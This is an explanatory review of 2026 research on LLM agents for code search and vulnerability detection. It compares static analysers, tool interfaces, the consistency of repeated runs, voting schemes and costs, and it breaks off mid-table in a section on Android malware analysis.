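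*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026) firmly concludes that they cannot. The paper compares Bandit, a static analyser for Python, with Snitch, a scanner the team built around three open-weight models that run on a laptop (gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5). The discussion section gives Snitch's false-positive rates as 49% to 90%, but the results table shows 14% to 89%. Snitch's recall never exceeded 25%. Bandit scanned each of the three projects in under a minute, while Snitch took one to four hours.

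Snitch puts one file at a time into a fixed prompt and asks for a list of problems. The paper describes no tool calls, so the model has no way to open a second file or check a suspicion, and Snitch is not an agent in the sense used here. It regularly wrongly reported passwords in a configuration file for local development as leaked secrets, and it often gave line numbers or file names that did not exist. These results are better evidence against prompting small models without tools than against tool loops.

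The result is also limited because recall here means the share of Bandit's medium- and high-severity warnings that Snitch repeated. One project had four such warnings, so its 25% recall is a single match, and another project had none. Leaving out one of Bandit's false alarms would lower Snitch's recall, and finding a real flaw that Bandit missed couldn't raise it. Yohn and colleagues note several plausible findings that Bandit missed, including a possible SQL injection.

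### A lighter agent on Node.js packages

More program analysis doesn't always make a better system. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) describes LLMVD.js, an agent that looks for flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The agent reads and searches the source code and runs tests, but it has no engine that computes data-flow paths. It confirmed 84% of the known flaws in public benchmarks by running code, while conventional analysis tools confirmed less than 22%. In a set of 260 recently released packages, it confirmed flaws in 36, while the conventional tools confirmed flaws in at most 2.

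LLMVD.js also beat PoCGen, which combines a language model with CodeQL's data-flow analysis and tests its results by running them. PoCGen starts from a written report of each flaw, which LLMVD.js did not have. Both systems run code and learn from the outcome, so the comparison is between two ways of using tools. LLMVD.js replaces the computed data-flow path with a test of whether the attack had its effect, which a path alone cannot show.

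JavaScript is an unusually good language for trying this. Programs can change their own structure while running, and the type of a value is often unknown beforehand, so conventional tools have to approximate or fail. Some stop with an error on newer language features. The packages are also small. Ni and colleagues found that nine in ten of the benchmark packages have fewer than about 32,500 tokens, and nine in ten of the recent ones fewer than about 147,000. A current model can fit a whole package of that size in its context, whereas the Linux network drivers that Codex and Claude Code scanned have 3.9 million lines.

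## Locating faulty code in ten repeated runs

Before an agent can fix a bug or confirm a flaw, it has to find the right place in the code, and it may search differently on each run. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether facts from static analysis make this search more accurate and more repeatable. Its system, CodeAnchor, writes the facts into the source files as comments, so the agent comes across them in its ordinary text searches, without a new tool.

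### Call links in the comments

CodeAnchor first analyses a Python project to find out which functions call each other, which classes inherit from which, and which files import which. It records only links that it can verify, so it misses some calls that a program sets up while running. The analysis took 7 seconds for a project of 73,000 lines and 133 seconds for one of 367,000. CodeAnchor then adds a comment to each function. In shortened form, the comment for `_tick_only`, a small helper function in the plotting library Matplotlib, looks like this:

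```python
# function _tick_only
# used by: Grid.__init__, Grid.set_label_mode
def _tick_only(...):
```

An agent that opens this function immediately sees links to two functions of the class `Grid` that call it. These are backward links, which connect a function to its callers. Forward links connect a function to the functions it calls. In the earlier example, `may_open` would get a forward link to `level_of`, and `level_of` would get a backward link to `may_open`.

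One of the test bugs made Matplotlib show wrong tick labels in a grid of plots. The fix changes both functions that call `_tick_only`. Without the comments, the agent found `_tick_only` and then searched for "Grid \_\_init\_\_", but it got 47 matches and missed the right class. With the comments, the agent went straight to both functions because the comment on `_tick_only` listed them as callers. It made 27% fewer tool calls and used 18% fewer input tokens. On a Django bug, however, the agent searched 29% less often with the comments but used twice as many input tokens because it explored more code.

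### Why comments and not another tool

Lin and colleagues tried offering the same links through an optional call-graph tool on 20 tasks, but the agent seldom called it and mostly searched the text instead. They don't say how often it used the tool, but figures are available from two other experiments with similar tools.

Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, gave three Claude models both text search and a language server, which provides the "find references" command in code editors. The models used the language server for at most 6% of their searches when they had to name the files that needed changing, but for 45% to 57% when they had to list every call to a function.

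The language server offered the models little benefit for finding files. Claude Opus 4.8 solved all those tasks with either text search or the language server alone, but used 6% more tokens with the language server. On the call lists, having only the language server raised this model's precision from 0.76 to 1.00, because text search also matches comments and unrelated functions with the same name. The language server didn't help the model find more of the real calls, and it returned only the location of each call, so the model had to open files to read lines that a text search would have shown.

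Explicit instructions don't guarantee that an agent will call a tool either. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, gave Claude Code a tool that lists the files connected to a given file and told it to call this tool before editing. Claude Code never called the tool in 51 of 88 runs. On average, it opened 99.5% of the files needed for the task in runs where it used the tool, compared with 80.2% in runs where it didn't.

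Those two figures come largely from different tasks, so they don't measure the tool's effect. The agent used the tool in all 31 runs on tasks whose required files a keyword search would miss, and in none of the 30 runs on tasks where a chain of imports connected the files. A fairer comparison uses only the first kind of task, where agents with the tool opened 99.4% of the needed files and agents without it opened 76.2%. Paipuru didn't check whether the resulting edits were correct.

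CodeAnchor's comments avoid the problem of unused tools because an agent reads them whenever it opens the file.

### Accuracy, steps and tokens

Lin and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.1-codex. The agent could search and open files but could not edit code or run tests. For each reported issue, it returned a ranked list of functions, and it succeeded if the top five included every function that the real fix changed. The prompt was the same in all conditions and did not mention the comments. The researchers used tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

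| Comments in the code | Lite, success | Lite, steps | Lite, input tokens | Verified, success | Verified, steps | Verified, input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 35.3 | 406,000 | 61.9% | 42.4 | 567,000 |
| Calls and inheritance | 85.4% | 33.7 | 446,000 | 63.1% | 40.9 | 618,000 |
| The same plus data flow and settings | 85.4% | 38.6 | 530,000 | 62.9% | 41.6 | 647,000 |
| Backward links only | 82.4% | 55.0 | 566,000 | 63.3% | 41.7 | 620,000 |

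Call and inheritance links raised the success rate by 2.2 points on Lite and 1.2 points on Verified, or about six tasks on each. The agent took slightly fewer steps but used 9% to 10% more input tokens. The plain agent already performed well. LocAgent, an agent that explores a project through a graph of its code, succeeded on 59.5% of the Lite tasks under matched conditions.

A better list of functions can also lead to more repairs. On 80 Verified tasks, Codex produced different top-five lists with and without the comments. The researchers gave both sets of lists to the same repair agent, which fixed 48 bugs with the lists from the commented code and 38 with the others. The ten extra fixes would add about two percentage points over the whole benchmark.

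Denser comments also recorded how data moves between functions and which settings each function reads. They helped with a few bugs in which a value passes through several functions, but overall accuracy was no better than with the simpler comments. On Lite, the agent used about five more steps and 19% more tokens. In the logs, dense comments sometimes led the agent to widely used helper functions before it reached the bug.

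Forward links can cause the same problem. If hundreds of functions call one helper, its name appears in the comments of all of them. Text searches then return many of these comments, and the agent may spend several steps reading utility code. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend keeping only backward links in large projects with many such helpers.

The evidence for that recommendation is thin. On Verified, backward links alone beat links in both directions by 0.2 points, or about one task. On Lite, they did worse than no comments. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to project size, which they say averages 35,000 lines on Lite and 120,000 on Verified. But both benchmarks include bugs from Django, which they elsewhere put at 367,000 lines, so it is unclear how much the projects differ in size.

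### Run totals and single tasks

To measure stability, Lin and colleagues took 50 tasks from each benchmark and ran the agent on them ten times, with and without call and inheritance comments. They first picked tasks where the two versions had disagreed, then added random ones, so results on these tasks may be less stable than usual. The table uses the agent's top five functions for the Lite scores and its top ten for the Verified scores.

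| Measure over ten runs | Lite, no comments | Lite, comments | Verified, no comments | Verified, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 74.0% | 77.2% | 42.2% | 46.8% |
| Variance of the run score | 0.00184 | 0.00050 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| Average variance of a single task | 0.0726 | 0.0626 | 0.0916 | 0.0832 |

On Lite, the standard deviation of the run score fell from 4.3 to 2.2 percentage points, or from about two tasks in 50 to about one. The standard deviation roughly halved, so the variance, which is its square, fell by 73%, although the paper describes the variance as roughly halved.

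Lin and colleagues report no significance test for this drop. A standard check is to divide one variance by the other:

$$\frac{0.00184}{0.00050} = 3.68$$

If the runs are independent, their scores are normally distributed, and comments have no effect on stability, then the larger variance would be more than about 4.03 times the smaller in 5% of comparisons with ten runs of each version. The observed ratio is just below that, so chance remains a possible explanation. For the top ten functions, the variance with comments was 0.00062, which gives a lower ratio of 2.97.

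The results for single tasks suggest a smaller effect. A task that the agent always solves or never solves has a variance of 0, while one that it solves half the time has a variance of 0.25. If the tasks vary independently of one another, the variance of the run score should equal the average task variance divided by the number of tasks:

$$\frac{0.0726}{50} \approx 0.00145, \qquad \frac{0.0626}{50} \approx 0.00125$$

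By this calculation, the comments should have reduced the variance of the run score by about 14%. The measured variance was somewhat higher than expected without comments and much lower than expected with them, so much of the 73% drop may be luck, with successes and failures on different tasks happening to cancel out. The task variances are more reliable because they use all 500 results per version, while the variance of the run score comes from only ten totals.

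On Verified, the variance of the run score fell by a factor of about 4.9, which is above the threshold. But the average task variance fell by only 9%, so the outcome of any one task remained almost as unpredictable as before. This smaller drop was not significant in Lin and colleagues' own test (p ≈ 0.11). They conclude that the comments stabilise the agent less on larger projects, where helpers distract it and searches take longer.

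A developer with one bug to fix cares more about success on that task than about the benchmark total, and someone scanning a program for vulnerabilities needs the same flaws to turn up each time. On the Lite tasks, the comments raised the chance of success in a single attempt by 3.4 percentage points. Over ten attempts, the agent succeeded at least once on 90% of the tasks with or without them. The comments thus helped it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, but did not increase the number it could solve at all.

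### Separate commands or a bare shell

Repeatability also depends on how an agent accesses its tools. In an August 2026 experiment for *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues gave agents nearly the same capabilities through six interfaces. In the simplest, the agent typed every command into a shell. Another kept the shell and added separate commands to search a project, view part of a file, replace text and create a file. An agent can already do all of this in a shell, but it has to write a correct command for each task.

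Three models attempted 65 real software issues ten times with each interface, for 11,700 runs in total. The share of successful runs was similar across interfaces, but the structured commands raised the chance that five runs would all succeed (pass^5) and the chance that nine would (pass^9).

| Model | pass^5, shell only | pass^5, structured | pass^9, shell only | pass^9, structured | Input tokens, shell only | Input tokens, structured |
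|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 4.6% | 10.6% | 2.0% | 9.4% | 980,000 | 662,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.0% | 30.4% | 26.6% | 28.0% | 950,000 | 1,141,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6% | 31.3% | 25.2% | 28.3% | 2,140,000 | 2,576,000 |

The 4.7-fold improvement in consistency that the paper highlights is Qwen3Coder-30B's rise in pass^9, from the equivalent of about one of the 65 tasks to about six. The stronger models gained the equivalent of one or two tasks. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs per task for the two open-weight models, Qwen and Kimi, and found similar gains. On three other sets of coding tasks, pass^5 rose by 8 to 16 percentage points for Qwen and by 0 to 4 points for Kimi.

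Qwen probably improved because it made fewer basic mistakes. With only a shell, it made 3.1 errors per run in its commands and edits, while the other two models made about half an error or less. The structured commands cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Attempts to use the wrong file or folder rose from 0.52 to 0.97, possibly because the structured commands report some of these errors when a shell command might not.

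The effect on token use also depended on the model. Kimi and Sonnet often combined several operations in one shell command, and the structured interface split these into separate steps. The model receives the whole history again at every step, so input tokens rose by 20% for these two models. Qwen combined fewer operations to begin with and saved tokens by making fewer errors.

With another interface, the agents wrote short Python programs instead of calling tools. They could do more in each step and needed 28% to 40% fewer steps than with the shell, but they weren't more consistent. Qwen's pass^9 fell to 0.2%, Kimi's fell slightly and Sonnet's stayed the same. A scratchpad for intermediate thoughts didn't help either, and pass^5 fell slightly for all three models. The notes mostly repeated reasoning that the models already wrote without the scratchpad.

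### A fixed order of steps

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, compared two ways of controlling the tool loop when a model translates COBOL, a language still common in banking and government. They tested both on a public suite of COBOL programs, with the same models, prompts and available tools. In one version, ordinary code controlled the loop and always applied the model's translation, validated it and tested it, in that order. In the other, the model chose the tools, their order, when to retry and when to stop.

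The table shows results over repeated runs. "Matching outputs" is the average share of tests on which the translation gave the same output as the original program. A run is fully successful only if the translation passes every test. "Low-end score" is the fifth-percentile share of matching outputs, meaning about 5% of runs scored lower.

| Model | Matching outputs, fixed order | Matching outputs, model's choice | Fully successful, fixed order | Fully successful, model's choice | Low-end score, fixed order | Low-end score, model's choice |
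|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

The fixed order of steps produced a slightly higher share of matching outputs, but all three models produced fully successful translations more often when they chose the steps themselves. The two measures can differ because a translation that fails one test in ten counts as a failed run but still has 90% matching outputs. When choosing the steps, the models may have kept repairing translations until every test passed, with a few worse failures as a result.

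Lwin and Kumar conclude that a fixed order makes results less variable without lowering quality. However, the fixed order had a lower rate of full success, which counts against the claim about quality, and the evidence on variability is weak. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the gap between the average and the low-end score was nearly the same in both versions. Only Grok Code Fast 1 had a clearly smaller gap with the fixed order, 1.0 point instead of 1.7.

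The translated programs passed more tests in total (9,006 with the fixed order and 8,986 with the model's choice) than the COBOL originals (8,886), which is odd if a correct translation should behave exactly like the original.

The reduction in token use is much clearer. For the programs that handle numbers and sequential files, a successful translation often took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens when the model chose the steps and 400,000 to 700,000 with the fixed order. Translation suits a fixed order because every program needs the same stages, whereas the next useful step in looking for a bug depends on what the agent has just found.

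### The same question in different words

All these experiments repeated the same prompts, but users phrase the same question in different ways. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (October 2026), Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much wording matters when models can call tools. They gave six open-weight models questions about molecules, graphs (networks of points and links), music, tables and mathematics, each in five wordings. The models always picked their most likely next token, so random sampling did not add to the differences between wordings.

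One question was how many heavy atoms a molecule has, which a tool could count. Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly under four of the five wordings. The fifth showed the molecule before the question, and the model counted the atoms in prose, reached its token limit without calling the tool and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's report in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

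Tools made the models more accurate on such questions. On molecules, the six models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 57% without tools and from 75% to nearly 100% with them. On graphs, it ranged from 75% to 92% without tools and from 83% to 97% with them.

But the wording now had more influence on how the models compared. If one model leads another by 10 points under one wording and trails it by 5 under another, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call the 15-point difference the pair's wording spread. On molecules, the median spread was 17 points when the models called tools and 2 points when the prompt contained the tool's report. Compared with reasoning without tools, a tool loop increased a pair's spread by a median of 12 points on molecules and 3 points on graphs.

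The difference comes mainly from how often a model calls the tool. Let $c$ be the share of questions for which it does so under a given wording, $a_1$ its accuracy on those questions and $a_0$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

$$a_0 + c\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time with the tool and 50% of the time without it. If it calls the tool for 95% of questions under one wording and 55% under another, its accuracy drops from about 96% to 76%, even though every tool report is correct. A missed call reduces accuracy more when the tool is more useful. When the researchers replaced half of the molecule reports with wrong ones, the models called the tool as often as before, but wording no longer had a detectable extra effect.

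On graphs, the clear increases in spread came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was in every pair that showed one. It called its tools in nearly every run under one wording of the prompt and in fewer than a third under another. It called them less when the prompt asked for the answer alone, and removing that request made its calls much more regular.

The way a model calls tools also matters. In the main experiment, the models wrote their calls as lines of plain text. When three of them used their built-in tool-calling format instead, they called a tool for every molecule question, and the extra sensitivity to wording disappeared. A different description of the tools had the same effect on another group of three models. On graphs, the built-in format reduced clearly affected comparisons from four of nine to one.

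These are small models, and one tool call answers each molecule or graph question. An agent looking for a bug must combine many tool results, and the experiment did not test bug finding. On the table and mathematics questions, which required combining several tool results, most models were less accurate with tools than without them. Some comparisons on these questions also depended on the wording, even with the built-in format. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B called its tools for 24% of questions under one wording and 84% under another.

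## Repeating the same vulnerability scan

Repeating an identical vulnerability scan can produce different findings. In 2025, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* reported that three runs with the same prompt on the same application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. Comparing such runs can't show where the variation comes from, because the agent decides both where to look and what to report. A September 2026 system from IBM Research separates these decisions by using ordinary code to select the places to examine and a language model only to judge them.

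### Turning patches into detectors

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, describe this system, BUGSTONE-E2E, which searches programs for repeats of known mistakes. They started with 19,325 serious vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026, identified the patches for 2,710 of them, and turned these into 1,033 rules. Each rule names the function calls to look for and describes what makes such a call unsafe. One rule draws on thirteen flaws in Python programs that passed outside data to the operating system's shell without quoting it. This made-up line has the same problem:

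```python
os.system("ls " + folder)
```

If an attacker can name the folder `photos; rm notes.txt`, the shell lists `photos` and then deletes `notes.txt`.

In the matching stage of a scan, a parser finds every call that a rule names, and fixed filters drop the clearly harmless ones. This stage uses no language model. The parser would find the `os.system` call above every time, but it can't determine whether an attacker controls `folder`.

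The judging stage addresses that question. A model running as an agent receives the rule and the matching call, and can read the surrounding code, the function's callers and any checks on the data. It then labels the call a flaw, a false positive or unknown, and gives its evidence. The agent handles matches in small batches, each from one rule and one source file. The full system also tries to confirm findings by running the program, but the repeated scans stopped before that step.

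### Ten scans of Pillow

Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, an image library for Python, ten times with GPT-5 mini and identical settings. Every scan produced the same 30,594 raw matches, and the filters removed the same 21,584. After removing duplicates, the system sent the same 8,115 candidates to the model in the same 1,345 batches. Any difference between the scans therefore came from the judging stage.

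The ten scans each reported between 125 and 147 locations, so the totals were fairly stable, but the locations varied from scan to scan. Together the scans reported 243 different locations, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. A typical scan reported 134 locations, 78 of which were each missing from at least one other scan.

The model gave 93.1% of the 8,115 candidates the same verdict all ten times. It looks more consistent when measured by candidate because most candidates were harmless calls that it always rejected. It switched between "flaw" and "false positive" on 509 candidates (6.3%), and these switches account for nearly all the variation in the findings. In 1,087 cases, a scan lacked a finding that another scan had reported. In 1,061 of these, the model had examined the code and called it a false positive.

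The 509 contested candidates came from 153 batches, and verdicts in the same batch tended to change together. A single changed judgment about a file can therefore add or remove several findings.

The model can judge the same location several times in one scan, probably because rules for different kinds of flaw match the same code. The number of "flaw" judgments gives some indication of whether a finding will recur in other scans, but not of whether it is real. Of the findings with several "flaw" judgments in a scan, 73.0% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 15.8% of those with only one.

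### What another scan adds

The table shows how many findings a given number of scans recovers on average. Its costs are the number of scans multiplied by the average of $161 per scan. Wu and colleagues also estimated, from how often each finding appeared, that unlimited scans would report about 302 locations. They used a method for estimating animal populations from repeated captures.

| Scans | Share of the 243 findings | Share of the estimated 302 | Model cost |
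|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3% | 44% | $161 |
| 3 | 75.8% | 61% | $483 |
| 5 | 85.7% | 69% | $805 |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | $1,610 |

The second scan adds 32 findings on average and the third adds 18. The tenth adds only five or six, since 55 findings appeared in just one of the ten scans.

These are counts of reports, many of which may be false. On 14 other projects, the system tried to confirm 2,125 findings. It rejected 1,099 of them and obtained evidence from a running program, such as a crash, for 644.

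Repeating the scan also cannot find a flaw that the matching stage misses or the filters remove. The old version of Pillow contains 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed and fixed. Fourteen never appeared among the raw matches, eight of them because the system had no rule for that kind of flaw, and the filters removed two more. The other five were among the 8,115 candidates that the model judges in every scan, so repetition can find at most those five. A typical scan reported one of them, and the ten scans together reported four.

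A flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL shows why a rule may be missing. The library could reuse a number that must be different for each encrypted message. This mistake lies in the sequence of messages, but the rules start from single calls, so they could not flag it.

An agent that chooses where to look has no such fixed limit, but its results may vary more. Ten scans of Pillow with OpenAI's Codex security scanner overlapped much less with one another than scans with BUGSTONE-E2E did, although Wu and colleagues warn that the two scanners report findings at different stages. The difference fits Lin and colleagues' finding that searches became steadier after they added call links to source files.

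### Snyk's five-run benchmark

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each. The models worked in Claude Code and could read the project files. The paper doesn't list all their tools, and those it mentions don't include a static analyser. It leaves reviews that combine a model with an analyser's output for future work.

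The reference was a list of 44 findings from Snyk Code, a static analyser. When a model reported one of these findings, it usually did so in every run. There were 158 matched findings, counting each configuration separately, and 134 of them appeared in all five runs. Of 161 additional findings, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one.

The reference findings came from Snyk Code, an analyser that Snyk sells. Snyk Code therefore gets a perfect score by design, and an additional finding is one that it did not report, so it may be real. One application builds a database command with `"DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + id`, which could let an attacker alter the command. The models reported this in all 25 runs, but Snyk Code did not. Snyk (2026) calls the omission a likely gap in its product and plans to add an independent answer key.

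The scoring may also exaggerate the difference in stability. A model matched a reference finding if it named the same type of flaw, even in the wrong file, but two additional findings counted as the same only if they gave the same type, file and line. A model that described one problem in two runs but cited neighbouring lines would therefore be scored as having two unstable findings.

Three of the five configurations produced 150 of the 161 additional findings. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced only five, and it reported all 25 of its matched findings in every run. But its average recall against the reference was 68%, compared with 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, which produced many more additional findings.

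### Three runs on WordPress plugins

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, June 2026) measured how consistently six models detected flaws that people had confirmed independently. The models were tested on four plugins for the website software WordPress, each with one publicly known vulnerability. They ran in command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex, with default settings and no added tools, and the prompts told them not to browse the internet.

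Each model scanned four plugins with each of five prompts, and ran each of these 20 combinations three times. A combination counts as consistent if the model found the known flaw in all three runs or missed it in all three. No model was consistent on all 20 combinations.

No model found the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin in any of the 90 runs. The plugin's five combinations count as consistent for every model, so the last column omits them.

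| Model | Known flaw found | Consistent, of 20 | Consistent without Responsive Lightbox, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 15 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 19 | 14 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 10 | 5 |

As with Pillow, individual results changed between runs even when the total did not. Qwen 3.5 found the known flaw in exactly 7 of the 20 combinations in every run, but only half of the combinations gave the same result every time. Claude Opus 4.6 found the most flaws but was less consistent than Gemini, which missed several of the same flaws in every run.

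Neef and colleagues checked only whether each report contained the known flaw. They did not verify the other findings, so the study can't show how stable the false positives were.

### Union, intersection and majority vote

Someone who repeats a scan has to decide which findings to keep. The union keeps every finding that appears in at least one scan, the intersection keeps those that appear in all scans, and a majority vote keeps those that appear in more than half. For three scans, the union corresponds to pass@3 and the intersection to pass^3. If each scan reports a given finding with probability $q$, independently of the others, a majority vote over three scans keeps it with probability $3q^2-2q^3$.

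| Item | One scan | Union of three | Majority of three | Intersection of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 80% of scans | 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| Reported in 30% of scans | 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Reported in every scan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never reported | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same calculation applies to real flaws and false positives. The union misses the fewest flaws but collects every scan's false positives. The intersection removes any finding that doesn't appear in every scan, whether real or false. Compared with a single scan, a majority vote is more likely to keep findings the model usually reports and less likely to keep those it usually doesn't. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that more votes make a yes-or-no answer more likely to be correct only if a single call is right more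 than half the time.

All three methods require the same number of full scans but leave different numbers of findings to check. After ten scans of Pillow, a reviewer would have to check 243 findings with the union and 56 with the intersection.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how many false alarms result from taking the union of repeated reviews. A model repeatedly reviewed 110 faulty Python functions and 150 correct ones. A single review caught 10.7% of the faulty functions on average. The union of eight reviews caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Pooling 20 reviews from three model families caught 48.2% of the faulty functions and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

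Eight independent readings, each with a 10.7% chance of catching each fault, would have caught about 60% of the faults, but the model consistently failed on many items, like the coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. Repetition can add little when the answers hardly vary. Another model, run at temperature 0, changed its verdict on only 3 of the 110 faulty functions, and its eight readings together caught 3.6%.

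Using a different model can help find vulnerabilities that repeated scans with the same model miss. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 model configurations, each of which scanned the same production codebase twice. A single scan found 68% to 91% of what the same configuration found across both scans. But even the best configuration's two scans together found only 60.4% of the 265 vulnerabilities confirmed across all configurations.

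The second model's ability also matters. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by one model caught 42.7% of them, while one review from each of two models caught 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the stronger of the two models, so the gain may have come from the stronger model's ability rather than from using two different models.

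False alarms often recur, which limits how many can be removed by keeping only the findings that appear in every scan. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had models review short programs twice. Only 28 of 167 wrongly rejected programs passed the second review, so 83% of these false alarms would have remained even if a program had to be rejected both times to be flagged.

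Rechecking only what the first scan reported approximates the intersection of repeated scans with less work. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's scanner, each model reviewed its own findings in a new session. The models rejected 1,232 reports, and a later review judged 680 of these to be true. Many of these true reports duplicated findings that the models had kept, but the recheck still lost an average of about a tenth of the distinct true findings in each scan.

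Majority voting works best when single answers are already good. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a system that looks for malicious proposals in organisations governed by online votes. One pass caught 93.2% of them, and a majority vote of three passes caught 97.7%. Using five or seven passes caught no more, but the cost rose in proportion to the number of passes.

A voting rule cannot distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code if the verdicts it combines don't. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combined four agents with different instructions to examine vulnerable Python code and the fixed versions. When a warning from any one agent was enough to flag a sample, the system flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable samples and 85.0% of the fixed ones. A weighted vote flagged 37.7% and 35.3%, respectively, so it gave far fewer warnings but was hardly better at telling the two apart.

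### Consistently wrong answers

One of the applications in Snyk's benchmark inserts a user's text into a database query and passes it to this function:

```js
function dbQuery(sql) {
  console.log("Query:", sql);
  return [];
}
```

In all 25 runs, the Claude models reported that an attacker could alter a database query. But the function, `dbQuery`, only prints the text and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. The models were equally consistent about the `DELETE` command in the other application, where they were probably right. One could tell the two cases apart by reading `dbQuery` or running the application, but not by checking whether the runs agreed.

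Conversely, all 90 runs missed a real vulnerability in the Responsive Lightbox plugin, so combining their results would not have found it. The plugin escapes a visitor's text so that browsers display it instead of running it as code, but then edits the escaped text in a way that makes an attack possible again. According to Neef and colleagues, the models that examined this code concluded that the escaping made it safe. The attack also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to ignore the code.

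## Cheaper models with tools against larger proprietary models

A cheap model with tools can outperform an expensive one without them. On the 50 smaller binaries of *ICALL-BENCH*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 74% with static tools, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% without them. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed 88% with tools, so it led DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 14 points when both had tools, compared with 16 when neither did. On the 50 larger binaries, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 38 points when both had tools.

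### The price of a correct answer

*ICALL-BENCH* gives costs only for the full set of 100 binaries. The table shows the runs with static tools. Its last column is the average cost divided by the share of binaries passed.

| Model | Passed | Cost per binary | Time per binary | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81% | $12.27 | 33 min | $15.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | $12.48 | 43 min | $17.33 |
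| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46% | $0.24 | 41 min | $0.52 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 25% | $0.58 | 111 min | $2.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% | $0.81 | 94 min | $3.52 |

The cost per success is 29 times as high with Claude Opus 5 as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the comparison isn't fair because the user can't tell which answers are right. For $24, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash analyses all 100 binaries and returns 46 answers that pass, 52 that contain errors and 2 that are incomplete. Only the incomplete ones are easy to spot. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because the user can't tell which one to keep.

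Suppose that a person can find out whether an answer passes, at a cost of $R$ dollars per binary. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, the cost per success becomes

$$\frac{c + R}{s}$$

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs less per success than Claude Opus 5 only when the cost of a check, $R$, is below about $15.60. If a check costs $100, a success costs about $218 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and $139 with Claude Opus 5. Some programs have thousands of indirect calls, so a thorough manual check would probably cost far more than $15.60.

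### Describing what Android malware does

Malware analysis also lacks an automatic check. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reports what a malicious Android app does and cites the code behind each claim. The system runs on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. The evidence is often scattered through the code. In one app, a component reads incoming text messages and queues them, and another component later sends them to a server, with no direct chain of calls between the two.

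Malaika, which dates from July 2026, combines three kinds of grounding:

- Domain grounding is a division of work modelled on human analysts. An Explorer investigates a suspicious function and proposes a behaviour, and a Reviewer sends the claim back if the evidence is too thin. Other model calls summarise the app's declared permissions and write the final report.
- Semantics grounding supplies facts about the program. Static analysis picks out functions that make sensitive calls or contain suspicious text, and the Explorer can request a function's summary, its callers or its class.
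- Knowledge grounding is a search tool for MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The Explorer may name a technique only if a retrieved entry matches behaviour it has already found.

Qian and colleagues compared Malaika with general coding agents on 20 apps, running each system three times. The table gives averages over the three runs, with technique counts totalled across the 20 apps. In one row, Claude Code was given a "skill", a set of written instructions for analysing Android malware.

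| Harness | Model | Recall | Precision | Correct techniques | False positives | Cost per app |
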